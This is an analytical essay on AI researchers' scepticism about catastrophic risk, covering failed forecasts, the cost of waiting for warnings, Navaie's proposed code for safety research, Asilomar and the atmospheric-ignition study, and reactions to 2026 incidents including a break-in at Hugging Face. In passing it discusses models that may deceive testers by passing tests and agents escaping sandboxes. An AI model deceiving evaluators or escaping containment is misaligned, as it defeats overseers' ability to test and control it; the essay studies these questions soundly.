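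*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the dispute, compares alchemy with cryptography before its modern theory. People used to trust a cipher because nobody they knew had broken it. Modern cryptographers state what an attacker can do and prove that breaking the cipher would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. They still rely on that belief, but they state it openly. Safety researchers would like to make such statements about AI agents but mostly can't yet.

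### Failed predictions

AI researchers also have reason to distrust bold claims. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Progress was much slower. The British government cut most of its funding for AI research after a scathing report in 1973, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers call the downturns that followed "AI winters".

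Warnings about AI relied on the same optimism. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before the end of the century and could design even better machines. He added that it would need to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. A researcher who had learned to ignore Simon's promise would naturally ignore Good's warning too. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, a profile of Russell, makes this connection explicitly, saying that slow progress made science fiction's fears seem far-fetched. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell recalls that the 1994 edition of his textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?" because people in AI weren't thinking much about that possibility, which he says was probably too far away.

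Researchers can reasonably discount claims of a kind that has often failed, but the discount should be limited. Suppose a researcher has seen ten bold forecasts fail and none succeed. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance that the next one comes true is (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8 per cent. That is low, but few people would board an aircraft with an 8 per cent chance of crashing. The rule also treats all the forecasts as alike, although today's forecasters have machines that can write software and Simon did not.

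Past failures do not seem to be a major cause of scepticism. If they were, researchers who lived through them should be more sceptical than younger ones, but seniority made little difference among AI Impacts' respondents. Hinton and LeCun both worked on neural networks when the approach was out of favour, and they now hold opposing views on catastrophic risk. More recently, forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. Respondents' combined forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, which gives researchers who learned to discount bold claims in the 1980s a reason to reconsider.

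### Arguments without data

Even a researcher with no memory of the AI winters may give theoretical arguments little weight, because a long argument can fail at any step. If an argument for catastrophe has five steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 33 per cent likely. At 60 per cent per step, the figure falls to 8 per cent. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of a chain of plausible steps, so a habit of asking for data protects them from arguments that are clever but wrong. However, this calculation covers only one route to disaster. If there are several, the total chance of disaster is higher than the chance of any one of them.

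Others reply that caution about beliefs is different from caution about decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, illustrated this in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A researcher who refuses to predict anything dramatic is showing the accountant's kind of caution, but the situation may call for the engineer's kind.

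The value of waiting for data depends on whether a warning comes before the disaster. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if nobody takes precautions, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of the precautions, and *w* the chance that a disaster would come after a survivable warning on which people act in time. Taking precautions now costs *C*. Waiting costs, on average,

*p*[(1 − *w*)*L* + *wC*]

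Suppose the disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the precautions. The table uses the final median estimates of the sceptics and the concerned specialists in the eight-week adversarial collaboration, and 5 per cent as an intermediate value. Waiting is better wherever it costs less than *C*.

| Chance of disaster | Cost of waiting if *w* = 0.9 | Cost of waiting if *w* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 0.12*C* | 0.01*C* |
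| 5% | 5*C* | 0.55*C* |
| 20% (concerned specialists) | 20*C* | 2.2*C* |

The sceptics should wait in both cases, and the concerned specialists should not wait in either. Someone with a view between theirs should wait only if warnings are very reliable, so Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that society will see problems early is very important. The calculation is biased towards early action because it assumes that precautions taken now would work. If nobody knows yet which precautions would help, some of the money spent on them will be wasted.

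Russell gave Quanta Magazine an example of a failure that people can learn from. If a domestic robot ran out of food for hungry children and cooked the cat, customers would stop buying such robots. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to prevent such failures, but this incentive depends on the customers surviving them.

### A stricter standard for safety research

If theoretical arguments are weak and waiting is dangerous, researchers could at least agree on how strong the evidence for a safety claim should be. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code for this. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, argues that ordinary AI research shows what a system can do, while safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. His code has eight principles:

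- Release the code, data and tests, or state what you are withholding, why, and when you will reconsider.
- Report failures as well as successes, along with funding and any privileged access to models.
- Match the strength of each claim to measured evidence.
- Have an independent team replicate or attack the main result.
- Keep data and models in stable, labelled versions that others can find later.
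- Try systematically to make the system misbehave, and describe the attacks.
- Keep a register of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures.
- Say which decisions the result can support and which it can't.

Claims with higher stakes must meet stricter requirements. An exploratory paper only has to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model has to satisfy all eight principles. Researchers may restrict dangerous material to vetted outsiders, but a committee must publish a record of the decision, signed by its members. To discourage empty compliance, organisers would randomly select some of the most important claims for independent checking.

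Navaie wants outsiders to be able to reconstruct and challenge a safety claim, which he calls auditability. He doesn't claim that the code can prove a system safe. He compares auditability to the way drug companies publish their trial protocols and side effects but not their manufacturing methods.

Current research is a long way from this standard. Navaie checked ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their limitations properly and four tested worst cases or deliberate attacks, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. When a practice appears in none of *n* papers, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval he used is

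1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²)

For ten papers this is about 28 per cent, so if the ten are typical, independent checks can't be common. Navaie coded all ten himself and treats the figures as provisional.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from 0 to 2 on each principle. No group of papers averaged 2 on any principle. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but his table gives averages from 0 to 1. This discrepancy matters less because a paper can score 1 for thorough checks by its own team. He again did most of the scoring, and he picked the papers as illustrations.

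A careful research group could meet most of the code's requirements now, since listing uncertainties and reporting failures mainly takes time. Independent verification is harder because a team replicating a claim about a company's newest model needs access to the model, money for computing and enough time to finish before the company replaces it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report show that outsiders can challenge a company's reasoning, but reviewing a report does not replicate its experiments.

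A company that accepts such checks when its competitors don't also loses time to them. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require the checks for important safety claims, and funders to spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on them. A funder with a safety research budget of $50 million a year would then spend $2.5 million to $5 million of it on checks. If a serious check cost $250,000, an invented figure, that would pay for ten to twenty a year.

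Some of Navaie's language sets a standard that nobody could meet. He warns that when a model passes a test, the pass may itself be evidence that the model is deceiving its testers. But if failing a test makes danger more likely, passing it must make danger at least slightly less likely, because the estimate before the test is a weighted average of the possible estimates after it. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, dangerous models hide it well enough to pass 90 per cent of the time, and safe models pass 99 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance of danger is

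(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 18.5 per cent

The test is nearly useless, which is a good reason to look for better tests but no reason to count the pass against the model.

Navaie admits that nobody knows whether papers that follow the code are more reliable. He proposes to compare them with similar papers that don't, and then to try the code at a conference, funder or laboratory. That would be worth doing before anyone made the code compulsory.

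### Scientists who acted before an accident

In the 1970s, molecular biologists working in a new field took burdensome precautions against harm that hadn't happened, so a field can become careful without first having accidents.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some of these experiments would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

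In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. (The Asilomar AI principles, which Navaie cites, came from a 2017 meeting there.) Experiments with greater estimated danger required stronger containment, and the most dangerous ones had to wait. For some work, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

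Recombinant DNA was only a few years old and had hurt nobody, so the simplest version of the maturity explanation must be wrong. A more careful version might still hold, because the biologists could learn from accidents in neighbouring fields. Millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and in 1973 smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. The biologists could also use methods that microbiologists already had for containing dangerous organisms.

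Physicists went further with even less experience. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, later wrote that they could not have built the bomb without a firm conclusion that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The people who wanted to continue had to show that it was safe, even though they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

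Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after the first test. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. They compared the gain *G*(*T*) with the loss *R*(*T*) and found that

*G*(*T*) < *R*(*T*) at every temperature *T*

even when they assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. That modesty was wise. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of a common form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

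Machine learning lacks a theory like the one that let the physicists reduce a frightening question to an inequality, so nobody can write down a similar condition for when an AI system will seek power. The biologists had no such theory either, but they could list the experiments that worried them. Their pause lasted only about seven months. There were few laboratories, most depended on public money, and nobody was selling a product yet. AI companies would have to pause work that investors have paid for, while competitors in several countries watched.

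These differences have little to do with a field's age. They suggest that scientists take early precautions when they agree on what could go wrong and when stopping would sacrifice little, or when the people running a single project can decide for everyone. AI researchers have such agreement on some narrow questions. For example, whether a given agent can escape a given sandbox is a question a team can define and test before it starts a training run.

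### Before and after the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's incidents and the break-in at Hugging Face can test the maturity explanation. If the field was careless because nothing had gone wrong, concern and precaution should have risen after July 2026.

The companies involved became more cautious. They paused work, improved their monitoring and agreed to let in outside evaluators. Some of their leaders also gave the reason that the explanation predicts. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei said in September that he had seen little sense in slowing AI down in 2023, when models could barely act as agents, but that the situation was now "totally different" because current systems provide much more evidence about what they can do and how they fail. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,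 wrote on 6 September that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes.

But AI was also improving quickly, which could have caused the same change without any incident. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was mainly about the prospect that AI would automate AI research. It had more than 1,100 signatures by 29 July, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow* (Hsiao, 2026). Anthropic had also discarded flawed training and moved engineers to security work before anyone knew of its incidents. Almost all the evidence of new precautions comes from a few companies, so it doesn't show whether university researchers have changed how they work.

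Some prominent sceptics have hardly changed their views. In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be a fire alarm for advanced AI, because people would always be able to dispute the warning signs. LeCun, for example, blames the break-in on bad sandboxes. But Kapoor and Narayanan did change their minds about the risks of testing, so demonstrations evidently persuade some people who give little weight to theory.

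The evidence about ordinary researchers is thin. AI Impacts carried out its last large survey in December 2024, nineteen months before the break-in. The small Cybernews survey came after it, in October 2026. Playtech reports that 39.2 per cent of its respondents wanted frontier development to slow down and 15.7 per cent wanted it to pause. Together these make 54.9 per cent, which matches the "more than half" in Sandle's article, so he was probably describing the same survey. An earlier one, reported by Tech Brew (2025), found less support for restraint, but it asked something else:

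| Survey | Question | Answers in favour of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Which speed of AI progress would make you most optimistic? | 34% chose slower |
| Tech Brew, reported April 2025 | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | About 40% said no |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | What should happen to the pace of frontier AI? | 39.2% slow down, 15.7% pause |

The rise from 34 to 55 per cent is too large to be due to chance alone, even with only 103 respondents. However, AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, while Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems. Its respondents were also a different mix, with 44 per cent from Europe. The comparison is consistent with growing concern but can't establish it.

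The survey does contain one sign of an engineer's attitude, which is to take precautions even against failures that seem unlikely, as when engineers inspect bridges they don't expect to fall down. Only 29.1 per cent of respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be somewhat or extremely negative. So at least a quarter of all respondents wanted frontier AI to slow down or pause without expecting it to turn out badly. Without an earlier survey that asked the same questions, though, nobody can say whether this attitude is new.

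The Forecasting Research Institute could still run a better test by repeating the question about AI catastrophes that it asked in late spring 2026, weeks before the break-in. It could ask the same people, and add questions about how closely they had followed the incidents and how much they had used the newest models. If the incidents caused estimates to rise, the rise should be largest among people who followed them closely, even when they had used the newest models no more than anyone else. AI Impacts could add the same questions to its next survey and ask whether respondents had changed any experiment because of the incidents.
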